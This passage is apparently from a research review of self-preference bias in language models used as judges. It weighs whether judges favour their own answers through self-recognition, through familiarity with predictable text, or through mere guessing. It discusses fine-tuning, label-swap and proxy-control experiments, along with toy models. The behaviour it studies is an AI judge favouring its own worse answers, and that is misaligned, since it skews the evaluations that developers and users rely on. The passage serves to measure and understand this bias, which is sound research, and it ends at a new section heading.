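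In the paper's preprint, Panickssery and colleagues argue that no list of controls can settle whether self-recognition causes self-preference. If a model recognises its own writing by its wordiness, then training it to detect wordiness should raise both recognition and preference, and wordiness would be the cue for recognition, not a confounder. That's fair, but it makes the account hard to refute, because almost any feature that changes both scores could count as a cue.

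### Which way the effect runs

The correlation could also arise because preference causes recognition. Panickssery and colleagues were concerned that a model might recognise its own summaries only because they were better, in which case there would be no favouritism. They had judges compare summaries written by the tuned models with summaries written by the originals. The average preference score for the tuned models' summaries was 0.46, slightly below even, and only 22% of the combinations of judge and collection scored above 0.51. They left out some tuned models whose writing had deteriorated, including a few that, according to their preprint, produced summaries consisting only of the characters "1" and "2".

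This rules out the idea that tuning made the models better writers. But the tuned judges seem to have graded summaries written before the tuning, so better writing couldn't have changed the scores they gave anyway.

The test also doesn't cover a simpler form of reverse causation, in which a judge that can't tell who wrote a summary guesses that the better one is its own. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found that current models often do this. Across models and types of text, how often a model claimed its own text from a pair was closely related to how often it preferred that text, with one explaining 61% to 89% of the variation in the other. This would also explain why GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had trouble telling their own summaries from a stronger model's. It can't explain the fine-tuning results, because the researchers trained recognition on the true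 author and preference followed.

Panickssery and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to check whether a judge prefers its own summary more strongly when it is more confident that the summary is its own. Across all pairs of articles, tau is the share where the article with the higher confidence also has the stronger preference, minus the share where it has the weaker one. For untuned GPT-3.5 on XSUM, tau was 0.41, which means that the two orderings agreed for about 70% of pairs.

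If recognition drives preference on each pair, we might expect tau to climb as recognition improves, but it doesn't climb steadily. These are the values on XSUM for judges tuned on XSUM:

| Tuning examples | GPT-3.5 recognition | GPT-3.5 tau | Llama 2 recognition | Llama 2 tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.41 | 0.514 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 0.69 | 0.592 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.674 | 0.66 | 0.526 | 0.58 |
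| 500 articles | 0.896 | 0.74 | 0.454 | 0.58 |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on two examples took its tau most of the way to its final value but hardly changed its recognition accuracy. Untuned Llama 2 had a tau of 0.73 when it was close to guessing about authorship, so it gave much the same answer whether asked which summary it wrote or which it preferred. The recognition account could still hold if judges favour text they identify as their own, even wrongly, but then their actual ability to recognise it would matter less than the paper's main result suggests.

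The researchers claim only that judges that are better at recognising their own text show more self-preference. They say this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, and that proof would need tools for examining a model's internal workings that didn't exist yet. They also say their controls can't establish that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognised that summary. To test this, they suggest paraphrasing a model's text so that the model can no longer recognise it, then measuring whether the preference goes away.

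### Swapping the names

In another experiment, which needed no training, Panickssery and colleagues put an authorship label in brackets after each summary and asked the judge which summary it preferred. The labels were correct in one condition and swapped in the other, so that the judge's own summary carried its rival's name. The scores are for the summary the judge actually wrote.

| Labels | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
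|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, true | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| XSUM, swapped | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| CNN, true | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| CNN, swapped | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, swapping the labels reversed the preferences of both GPT models. GPT-4's preference shifted a lot, while GPT-3.5's only just crossed the midpoint. The labels made little difference on CNN, and they did not affect Llama 2's preferences on either dataset.

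GPT-4's XSUM result fits the recognition account well. GPT-4 gave its own summary a score of 0.705 without labels. A true label raised the score only to 0.73, but a false one cut it to 0.32. If GPT-4 had already recognised its own summary, a true label would add no information.

But the experiment shows only that an author's name can change GPT-4's verdict, not that GPT-4 infers the author when there's no name. GPT-4 also may not have recognised the name as its own. The system message didn't tell it which model it was, and it might have picked the summary labelled GPT-4 because it had learned that GPT-4 writes well. Swapping names between two models other than the judge would have helped to separate the effect of reputation from self-preference. Chae and colleagues, who later ran their own label experiments, read their results as broadly in line with the recognition account.

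The CNN result is ambiguous. GPT-4 was better at recognising its CNN summaries, so it may have realised the labels were false, or it may have liked something in those summaries enough to outweigh the labels. Oddly, Llama 2's preference for its own summaries was about 0.51 on both collections without labels and 0.82 or more with them, whether the labels were true or false.

### Teaching a judge to claim another model's text

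All of this work dates from 2024 and used models that have since been superseded, but the later experiments discussed below test each part of the argument. In one of them, St. Amand and colleagues, including Shi Feng, who also worked on the original study, repeated the fine-tuning. They trained three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.0 30B) to recognise their own text. Each run used only 100 examples, a fifth of them for validation, drawn from chat, summaries, code or questions about safety.

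Training models to recognise their own text again raised their preference for it. When the tuned models chose the better of two texts, they typically chose their own 25 percentage points more often. Their preference typically rose by only 7 points when they judged one text at a time.

The researchers then used the tuned models as judges on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions, where a judge ranks the answers of all the models, including its own. This format is much less like the training prompts, so it better tests whether the preference is general. After training on pairs of chat answers, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average than before, and Qwen 0.45 places higher. Training on single chat answers gave smaller gains of 0.14 and 0.37 places. Training on other kinds of text, or with the texts presented as the model's own earlier turns in a conversation,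 gave weaker and less consistent results.

Llama 3.1 did the opposite, ranking its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions, even though it chose its own text more often when asked directly for a preference. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that this may be noise, or that Llama 3.1, the smallest model, had trouble extending a choice between two texts to a ranking.

They also tried to separate the effect of recognition from that of greater sensitivity to style. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, and trained Qwen to claim the text of GPT-OSS 120B, a larger relative of the first model. They reasoned that a judge's preference should shift to the newly claimed text if it favours whatever it believes it wrote, but not if training only makes it more sensitive to style. Both judges' preferences shifted, with GPT-OSS 20B ranking Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher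 than before and Qwen ranking GPT-OSS 120B's answers 0.33 places higher.

This is good evidence that training determines which text the judge favours, and that the judge need not have written that text. It's weaker evidence that a belief about authorship causes the preference. The training repeatedly rewarded GPT-OSS for picking text in Qwen's style, and a judge that had simply learned to pick that style would also rank Qwen's answers higher. Training that looked less like the judging task had weaker effects, which fits that explanation but would also fit a recognition skill that transfers imperfectly.

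Neither study ran a further control that could help to tell the two explanations apart. Researchers could train GPT-OSS on the same pairs, with the same right answers, but ask "Which of these did Qwen write?" instead of "Which of these did you write?" If GPT-OSS came to favour Qwen's answers just as much, the preference would not depend on GPT-OSS treating the text as its own. If it favoured them only after being trained to claim them, the recognition account would have the causal evidence it still lacks.

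## The case that much measured self-preference is neither

Familiarity and self-recognition are two proposed reasons why a judge votes for its own answer when a rival's is better. A simpler one is that the judge can't tell which answer is better. A model that gets a question wrong probably lacks the knowledge to spot the right answer when a rival supplies it. If it then chooses more or less at random, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time. Roytburg and colleagues argue that earlier studies counted many such votes as self-preference. They compare the judge to a student who can't solve a problem unaided and has to guess when it appears in a multiple-choice exam.

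Chen and colleagues found some evidence for the premise. Across 11 judges, models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in programming. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a judge that always voted for itself would also become more "accurate" as its answers improved. The correlation also compares whole models, while the artefact account depends on a judge being less accurate on the particular questions it failed.

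### The outcome-matched proxy test

Roytburg and colleagues begin by splitting their bias measure (average self-vote minus the share of cases in which the judge's answer is better) into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot \text{ILSP} \;-\; \text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})$$

Acc is the share of cases in which the judge's answer is better, LSP is its average vote for itself in those cases, and ILSP is its average vote for itself in the other cases. The judge in the earlier example had a bias of 0.10, and its answer was better 60% of the time. Its unearned votes add 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the bias, and the votes it wrongly withheld from itself subtract 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

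Only ILSP counts votes for a worse answer, so the researchers focus on it. A perfect judge would have an ILSP of 0, and earlier work treated anything above 0 as bias. But a judge that picks at random has an ILSP of 0.5 without favouring its own answers. The right baseline is how often the same judge votes for wrong answers in general on the same questions.

To find that baseline, they swap the judge's answer for an outcome-matched proxy. Suppose judge $J$ and another model $K$ both got question $x$ wrong, and a rival got it right. The judge first compares its own answer with the rival's, and then compares the other model's answer with the same rival's answer. Let $v_J$ be the probability that it votes for its own answer in the first comparison, and $v_K$ the probability that it votes for the other model's answer in the second. The quantity of interest is the difference

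$$\Delta(x) = v_J(x) - v_K(x)$$

If the judge gives 0.60 to its own wrong answer and 0.55 to the other model's, the old measure is 0.60 and the new one is 0.05. The second comparison doesn't include the judge's own answer, but the question is just as hard. Where several models qualify as proxies, the researchers average over them. They then average $\Delta$ over all such questions and check whether the result is reliably above zero with a paired t-test, which divides the average by its standard error.

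They applied the test to 37,448 pairs from re-runs of four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets. The studies were Chen and colleagues' work on checkable answers; *Beyond the Surface*, on open-ended instructions, truthfulness and translation; the original summarisation study by Panickssery and colleagues; and an experiment that reworded answers to disguise their authors. The open-ended tasks have no answer key, so an answer to one of them counts as "worse" if at least two of three unrelated models preferred the rival's answer.

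### How much the control removes

Roytburg and colleagues report that the control removes 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results (28 of 54) stay statistically significant. The 89.6% is easy to misread because it is the fall from one kind of quantity, the judge's vote for its own wrong answer, to another, the difference between that vote and its vote for the proxy. A judge that gave 90% to its own wrong answers and 50% to everyone else's would plainly favour itself, yet this formula would give a fall of 56%.

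Excluding the news summaries, which raise separate problems, the judges gave on average about 39% of the vote to their own worse answers and about 34% to equally bad answers from other models. The difference is five points, whereas the older method would have reported 39. The results vary a lot around the average, as the selection below shows. The proxy column is the own-answer vote minus the difference.

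| Judge and task | Cases | Vote for own worse answer (%) | Vote for proxy's (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 58 | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 324 | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 50 | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, QuALITY | 2,146 | 35.3 | 28.8 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QuALITY | 2,259 | 30.0 | 36.5 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QuALITY | 2,341 | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
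| GPT-4, CNN summaries | 59 | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 104 | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

The clearest remaining self-preference is on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge. Seven of 11 judges still favoured their own answers there, and the effect grows with model size. For the Qwen2.5 models, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the differences are 2.8, 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points. Incompetence can't easily explain that pattern, since the larger models are more competent. Roytburg and colleagues were surprised to find self-preference on a task with right answers, and suggest that later training may have led the models to prefer certain ways of arguing.

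Even on MMLU, some of the largest raw self-preference scores mostly disappear when compared with the judge's preference for other models' answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave 99.6% of its vote to its own wrong answers over right ones from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but it also gave about 87% to other models' wrong answers in the same position. Presumably the small model explains even its right answers badly, and the judge marks it down whichever model it is compared with.

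The strongest evidence of no self-preference comes from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Two of the three judges gave a larger share of the vote to other models' wrong answers than to their own. Each judged more than 2,000 cases, so too little data can't explain the result. Llama 4 Scout, the largest of the three, still showed a small self-preference.

### The summarisation re-run

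The news summaries seem to be the worst result for the recognition account, because Panickssery and colleagues built it using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges. On both news collections, both models gave their own losing summaries roughly half the vote and the proxies' losing summaries 67% to 70%. GPT-3.5 gave its own losing summaries 22.2 points less than the proxies' on CNN and 19.8 points less on XSUM.

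However, the proxies for GPT-4 were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all more than a year newer than GPT-4. The matching only guarantees that GPT-5, acting as the oracle, judged GPT-4's summary and the proxy's to be worse than the same third summary, and one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. If the newer models' losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, a fair judge would give them more votes, which could mask a modest preference by GPT-4 for its own text. The negative sign is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 disfavours its own writing.

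GPT-4's high score for its own CNN summaries in the original experiment came from every article, including the many where its summary may well have been the best. The re-run also covers only the 59 cases where GPT-5 judged GPT-4's summary to be worse. In those cases GPT-4 chose its own summary about half the time, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for its own text. But the re-run doesn't test whether GPT-4 favours its own summaries in the other pairs.

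### Are the proxies really equivalent?

A judge and its proxy can both be wrong but choose different answers. If the correct choice is B, the judge chose C and the proxy chose D, the judge may vote for its own answer because it rates C as correct, not because it prefers its own wording. The proxies may also write less well than the judge. This would matter most for the strongest judges, because few models match them.

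Roytburg and colleagues checked both problems. In one check they kept only proxies that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. In the other they kept only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy. These are the average differences across mathematics, MMLU and programming for the three judges with the largest effects when every proxy counts, with standard errors in brackets:

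| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 (1.7) | +7.9 (2.5) | +7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 (1.7) | +11.8 (2.4) | +3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.4 (1.8) | +13.5 (2.3) | +2.1 (3.2) |

They conclude that the choice of proxies doesn't change the findings. That seems right for the same-answer check, where all three judges still preferred their own version of a mistake that the proxy also made, so agreement with the content doesn't fully explain the preference. The accuracy check supports their conclusion less well. With closely matched proxies, all three effects shrink, and only Qwen2.5-72B's is still more than twice its standard error. Some of the preference that remains in the main test could therefore be due to better writing by the stronger models.

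The researchers also removed proxies made by the judge's own developer, in case a judge favours its relatives, and the results barely moved.

### What a null result rules out

A difference of zero does not mean that the judge has no taste for text like its own. Suppose, as a simplification, that a judge's vote for a wrong answer adds up from three parts: a baseline $b$ for how easily the question fools it, a reward $f$ for each unit of predictability $F$, and a bonus $r$ if it recognises the answer as its own. Then

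$$\Delta = (b + fF_J + r) - (b + fF_K) = f(F_J - F_K) + r$$

The baseline cancels, as intended. But if the proxy's text is as predictable to the judge as its own, the reward for predictability also cancels, however large $f$ is. Suppose the judge gives 30% to an unfamiliar wrong answer and adds 15 points for text as predictable as its own. It then gives 45% to both its own answer and an equally predictable proxy, so the measured difference is zero. With a proxy that earns only 5 points for predictability, the measured difference for the same judge is 10 points.

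A null result therefore counts against recognition more than against familiarity. If familiarity drives the preference, a judge should treat equally predictable text by another author just like its own, which would produce a null result. Recognition could still be at work, because a judge that mistook the proxy's answer for its own would give both answers the bonus. But where the answers are well matched in quality, a null result rules out a sizeable bonus for text the judge has correctly identified as its own.

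A positive difference is also ambiguous. A model's own answers are generally more predictable to it than others' answers, so $F_J - F_K$ is probably above zero in many cases, and either term could explain Qwen2.5-72B's 19.3 points. Roytburg and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, so their data can't separate the two.

They also offer a second piece of evidence that uncertainty lies behind the votes. They computed the entropy of each vote, which is 1 bit when the judge is split evenly and 0 when it is certain, and found that a judge's entropy was about the same whether it was judging its own wrong answer or a proxy's (a correlation of 0.85). This is weak support, because entropy doesn't show which way the judge leans. A judge that gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the proxy's 0.2 strongly favours itself, yet its entropy is 0.72 bits in both cases.

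If uncertainty is the cause, letting the judge reason before it votes should also help. Chen and colleagues found that it did. Roytburg and colleagues call the benefit inconsistent, citing rises for the Qwen judges and on MMLU. But in their corrected figures, across five judges and three tasks, the difference was smaller with reasoning in 11 of 15 comparisons, including all five on MMLU. The exceptions were mostly in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-14B went from −2.8 to +18.4 points. The two sets of figures are based on very different numbers of cases, so the comparison is rough.

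### How much is left to explain

Neither account is needed to explain much of the raw tendency of strong models to vote for themselves. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between how many problems a model solves and how often it votes for itself, as we'd expect if better models win more often. Votes for their own wrong answers over a rival's right ones do need explaining. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 73% of the cases where only the rival was right, against 52% of all cases. After the proxy control, the comparable excess is the 19.3 points in the table above.

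The proxy test covers only cases where the judge's answer is worse. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good rivals, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline: how often it picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

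Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had a bias close to zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

As defined, the baseline used by Yang and colleagues can't subtract general tastes in style, although they say it does. It includes each outside pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one. If the judge consistently prefers one of the two, for whatever reason, that pair counts as one hit and one miss. The baseline is therefore half the rate at which the judge sticks to its choice when the order changes. A judge that prefers bullet points and always writes them would score a high bias here even if authorship had no effect on its choices. Llama 3.2 3B's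 near-zero score has a different problem, since the model stuck to its choice in only about 1% of outside pairs and mostly chose by position.

The equal-quality pairs are also matched less precisely than the 0.25 threshold suggests, because the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. Three human experts grouped a sample of difficult cases by quality and agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs.

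These figures are hard to reconcile with the clinical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, in which all eight judges placed their own answers higher than outside judges did. The two studies used different tasks, models and baselines. Ansari and colleagues compared each judge's rankings with those of other judges, while the other study compared each judge's treatment of its own answers with its behaviour towards outside pairs. Ansari and colleagues argue that self-preference depends on the individual judge and not on the quality of its answers, since the two GPT judges showed the largest bias while their answers ranked second and fourth. The spread among the 20 judges of Yang and colleagues fits that view.

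Neither account easily explains the judges that disfavour themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 presumably finds its own answers predictable and may well be able to recognise them, yet it preferred rival answers that scored the same. Either another preference outweighed its preference for familiar text, or it recognised its own answers and marked them down.

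## What each account predicts for reworded, mislabelled and unrelated-model text

The familiarity and recognition accounts both explain why a judge would favour its own answer, so an experiment can only choose between them where they predict different verdicts. Each is a causal chain that begins when the judge's own model writes an answer, and a third chain combines them:

- Familiarity: own authorship → low perplexity → preference
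- Recognition: own authorship → the judge identifies the answer as its own → preference
- Mixed: own authorship → low perplexity → the judge identifies the answer as its own → preference

In the mixed chain, the judge recognises its writing by how predictable it is. Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2024) consider this possibility for a small Meta model in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They reserve "true" self-recognition for knowledge of one's own writing style, and treat perplexity as a way to pass a recognition test without that knowledge. In their argument about wordiness, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (the summarisation study) instead count any cue the judge uses as part of recognition. Under either definition, a judge that follows the mixed chain will claim as its own, and favour, any text it finds predictable enough, including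 text it didn't write.

### Why ordinary verdicts can't separate the chains

Own authorship and low perplexity usually come together, and a little mathematics shows why. Let $P$ be the judge's model and $Q$ the model that wrote the text, each choosing the next token according to its own probabilities. The average negative log-probability that $P$ gives to $Q$'s choice is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[-\ln P(y)\right] = H(Q) + D(Q\,\|\,P)$$

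The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied $Q$'s choices are. The divergence $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$'s probabilities are from $P$'s, and is zero when the two models are the same and positive otherwise. It therefore raises the judge's perplexity on another model's text but not on its own. If the two models write with about equal variety, the judge's own text has the lower perplexity.

Text from a very formulaic writer can be more predictable to the judge's model than the model's own text. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the judge's model would write "however" 90% of the time and "but" 10% of the time. Its own choices there have an average negative log-probability of 0.325. If another model always writes "however", its choices average only 0.105. Several of the tests below depend on finding text like this.

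A toy model shows what the usual overlap does to the evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge picks its own answer over a rival's equally good one, averaged over both orders. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 0 when the judge is evenly split and positive when it leans towards itself. The toy model makes them the sum of a perplexity term and a recognition term:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\,\ln\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{rival}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{own}}} + r\,(s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{rival}})$$

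Here $w$ is the weight the judge puts on log-perplexity, $r$ is the bonus it gives to an answer it identifies as its own, and $s$ is 1 for such an answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose the judge's own answer has perplexity 4 and the rival's has perplexity 8. If the perplexity weight $w$ is 1 and the recognition bonus $r$ is 0, the log-odds of the judge picking its own answer are ln 2, or 0.693, so it does so 67% of the time. If the judge recognises its answer, the rate is also 67% when $w$ is 0 and $r$ is 0.693, or when $w$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.347. A single observed rate of self-votes therefore can't determine both $w$ and $r$.

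Testing the judge against rivals of varying predictability would help a little to tell the two accounts apart. Against a rival at perplexity 12, the familiarity account predicts that the judge votes for itself 75% of the time, while the recognition account still predicts 67%. But less predictable text is often worse, so a judge that judged only on quality would also vote for itself more often against that rival.

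*Who Judges Matters* fits a similar equation to real verdicts, with one term for shared model family, one for the judge's own log-probabilities and several controls, including quality and length. Such a regression estimates each term's effect from how the terms vary in the data, so it can't rule out the common cause that the paper warns of. The paper therefore calls for experiments that change predictability while holding quality fixed.

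### The predictions side by side

In the toy model, the mixed chain has no direct perplexity term ($w = 0$, $r = 0.693$), but the judge's belief about authorship depends on perplexity. If the judge always claims text at perplexity 4 as its own and never claims text at 8, then it claims text half the time at 5.66, which is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

Two other explanations share a column because they make the same predictions, as long as the changes in the table alter neither the quality of the answers nor their conclusions. The artefact account attributes the 67%, and so the log-odds of 0.693, to a difference in quality that the judge has correctly detected. The second explanation is shared belief, a term from *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025). A judge may favour an answer because it agrees with the answer's content, whatever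 the style, and it will usually agree with its own conclusions.

Each row compares a tested answer with another answer, and the percentage is the share of votes for the tested answer. Each row also gives the judge's perplexity on each answer, with the tested answer first.

| Tested answer | Perplexities | Familiarity | Recognition | Mixed | Artefact or shared belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own | 4 and 8 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
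| Unrelated model's, predictable | 4 and 8 | 67% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Unrelated model's, less predictable | 8 and 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Sibling model's | 4 and 8 | 67% | 50–67% | 67% | 67% |
| Judge's own, against an equally predictable rival | 4 and 4 | 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Judge's own, two synonyms swapped in | 5.66 and 8 | 59% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| Judge's own, after the judge paraphrases the rival's | 4 and 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
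| Judge's own, paraphrased by a third model | 8 and 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Judge's own, with authorship labels swapped | 4 and 8 | 67% | 33% | 33% | 67% |

### Changing the author

Replacing the judge's answer with an unrelated model's answer at perplexity 4 leaves the familiarity prediction at 67%, because the formula doesn't include the author. The recognition account predicts 50%, because a judge that favours only what it recognises has no reason to favour this text. The mixed chain also predicts 67%, because the judge misidentifies the text as its own. The test can therefore show that the judge favours text it didn't write, but not whether the judge identifies that text as its own. Researchers can check this by asking the judge, in a separate prompt, which answer it wrote.

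For an unrelated model's answer at perplexity 8, the predictions of the familiarity, recognition and mixed accounts fall to 50%, while the artefact account's prediction stays at 67%. Roytburg and colleagues ran a similar proxy test, but they matched answers on outcome, not perplexity. On the artefact account, the figure would be near 50% if the judge were guessing, but changing the author would still make no difference. Harder questions would change the result, because the judge would vote for the worse answer more often, whether or not it was its own.

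A judge is more likely to mistake another model's text for its own if that model is a sibling, meaning one from the same developer or lineage. *Who Judges Matters* measured a twofold gap in predictability between same-family and other text, the same ratio as in the toy model. The familiarity account therefore predicts a preference rate of about 67%. The recognition account predicts 50% if the judge can tell itself from its sibling, and anything up to 67% if it can't. Siblings probably also share training data, and may reach the same conclusions and make the same mistakes, which would lead a judge to favour their answers because it agrees with them. So a preference for siblings is, by itself, weak evidence for either account.

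The opposite approach is to keep the judge's own answer and find a rival that is just as predictable. In the toy model, familiarity then predicts an even split, while recognition predicts that the judge picks its own answer 67% of the time. The mixed chain also predicts an even split, since a judge that relies on perplexity can't tell the two answers apart.

The texts have to be closely matched on perplexity, however. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* sorts all outputs into four equal groups by their perplexity for the judge, then compares the judge's own texts with the others within each group. Suppose that in the most predictable group, the judge's own texts have a typical perplexity of 3 and the others 4.5. A judge that responds only to perplexity would still prefer its own text 60% of the time, which would look like a preference based on authorship.

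Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing pairs with the same difference in log-perplexity, as *Fairness or Fluency?* does when it looks for language bias. If they did the same for authorship, a judge with both terms ($w$ = 1 and $r$ = 0.693) would pick its own answer at perplexity 4 over a rival at 8 in 80% of cases, but another model's answer at 4 over the same rival in only 67%. If the answers are equally good, the difference would be the effect of recognition.

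The rubric study also splits a judge's own outputs by whether the judge identifies each one as its own. If two of these outputs have the same perplexity but the judge identifies only one as its own, the familiarity account predicts that it will treat them equally, while the recognition account predicts that it will favour the one it identified. But the judge would also favour that one if it were simply guessing that the better answer is its own.

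### Changing the words

Mahbub and Feng have an outside model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, on the theory that small changes in wording can stop the judge from recognising it. This should reduce self-preference if the recognition account is right, but also if the familiarity account is right, because the new words aren't the ones the judge would have chosen.

Suppose we replace two tokens of a 16-token answer with synonyms, which lowers the probability at each position from 0.48 to 0.03 and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. Each swap adds ln 16, or 2.77, to the total negative log-probability. The average per token rises from 1.39 to 1.73, and perplexity rises from 4 to 5.66. The familiarity account then predicts that the judge will pick its own answer 59% of the time, down from 67%. If the swaps stop the judge from recognising its answer half the time,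 the recognition account predicts 58%, the average of 67% when it recognises the answer and 50% when it doesn't. The one-point difference between the predictions is too small for any realistic experiment to detect.

Testing longer answers might help distinguish the accounts. In a 160-token answer, the same two swaps would raise perplexity only to 4.14, and the familiarity prediction would barely change, to 66%. If two synonyms in a long answer caused a large drop, average perplexity would be an unlikely explanation, and the judge would need to be using particular words as its cue.

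Swapping words can also make an answer worse, which would lower the judge's vote whichever account is right. Mahbub and Feng control for this by having each judge also assess edited answers from pairs written by two other models. If the edits only damaged the text, a judge should react about as strongly to edits in other models' answers as to edits in its own.

This control doesn't remove perplexity as an explanation. Mahbub and Feng cite work on detecting machine-written text, which relies on a small edit raising perplexity more for the model that wrote the text than for other models. Suppose an outside judge gives both answers in a pair a perplexity of 6, and gives the two words to be replaced a probability of only 0.12 each. Replacing them with words at 0.03 raises the edited answer's perplexity to 7.14, and the outside judge's vote for it falls from 50% to 46%. The drop is 4 points, compared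 with 8 for the judge that wrote the answer. A judge that couldn't recognise its own text would therefore still react more strongly to edits in its own answers.

If the judge paraphrases the rival's answer, both answers are in its style and have a perplexity of about 4. The perplexity term disappears, and so does the recognition term, because the judge has equal reason to claim both answers. All three chains then predict that the judge picks its own answer 50% of the time. If a third model rewrites the judge's answer instead, that answer's perplexity rises to about 8, the judge no longer recognises it, and the prediction is again 50%. Panickssery and colleagues proposed this second test, but the familiarity account predicts the same fall.

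A third model's paraphrase can help distinguish the two accounts if researchers also measure its perplexity. If the paraphrase has perplexity 5 and the judge fails to recognise it, the familiarity account predicts 62%, while the recognition account still predicts 50%.

Paraphrasing is a better test of shared belief because it changes the wording but keeps the conclusions. A judge that favours its own answer because it agrees with it should still do so after the rival's answer is rewritten in the same style. However, a modest remaining preference wouldn't prove shared belief, because a conclusion the judge rejects can raise perplexity even in the judge's own wording. If that keeps the rival's perplexity at 5, the familiarity account predicts 56% self-preference. None of these accounts, in the additive form used here, predicts that self-preference would rise when the judge paraphrases the rival's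 answer. A rise would suggest that the paraphrase damaged that answer, or that the judge gives content more weight when style no longer distinguishes the answers.

Mahbub and Feng separate style from belief more directly in multiple-choice questions. They pair the option the judge chose with the rival's explanation, and the rival's option with an explanation written by the judge's model. If the explanation from the judge's model has perplexity 4 and the rival's has 8, the familiarity and recognition accounts both predict that the judge picks the rival's option 67% of the time, while the shared-belief account predicts 33%. The artefact account predicts that the judge favours whichever combination seems better to it.

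### Changing the stated author

An authorship label changes what the judge believes about a text without changing the text, so the familiarity account predicts that swapping the labels will make almost no difference. Chae and colleagues point out that familiarity can't explain why identical texts receive different scores under different labels. The recognition account predicts that if the judge believes the swapped labels, the bonus moves to the rival's answer and the share of votes the judge gives its own answer falls to 33%. The mixed chain predicts the same, because the label replaces perplexity as the source of the judge's belief.

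A well-designed label experiment presents every text both as the judge's own and as someone else's, regardless of who wrote it. Chae and colleagues also avoid naming any model, which removes the effect of reputation.

But a label tests the effect of believed authorship, not whether the judge can recognise its own text unaided. Consider a judge that has a weight of 1 on log-perplexity and gives a bonus of 0.693 to text it believes is its own, but cannot recognise its own text. Without labels, it picks its own answer 67% of the time, entirely because of perplexity. This rises to 80% with true labels and falls to 50% with swapped labels. The labels have a large effect even though recognition plays no part in the judge's self-preference when there are no labels. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that supplying a label differs from inferring authorship from the text.

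If labels have no effect, the result is also hard to interpret, because the judge may disbelieve a false label. Labels could still help to separate the familiarity account from the mixed chain, which make the same prediction in nearly all the other rows of the table. An experimenter could tell the judge that other models wrote both answers. If the judge believes this, the recognition bonus disappears while the perplexities stay at 4 and 8, so the mixed chain predicts 50% and the familiarity account 67%. To check whether the judge believes the labels, the experimenter would need to ask it who wrote each answer while the labels are in place.

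## Whether models recognise their own writing, and by what cue

A judge can favour an answer for being its own only if it can recognise that answer without being told who wrote it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 recognised its own news summaries fairly well, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 performed close to chance. Later tests of many more models have given conflicting results.

### Models that pick the best answer

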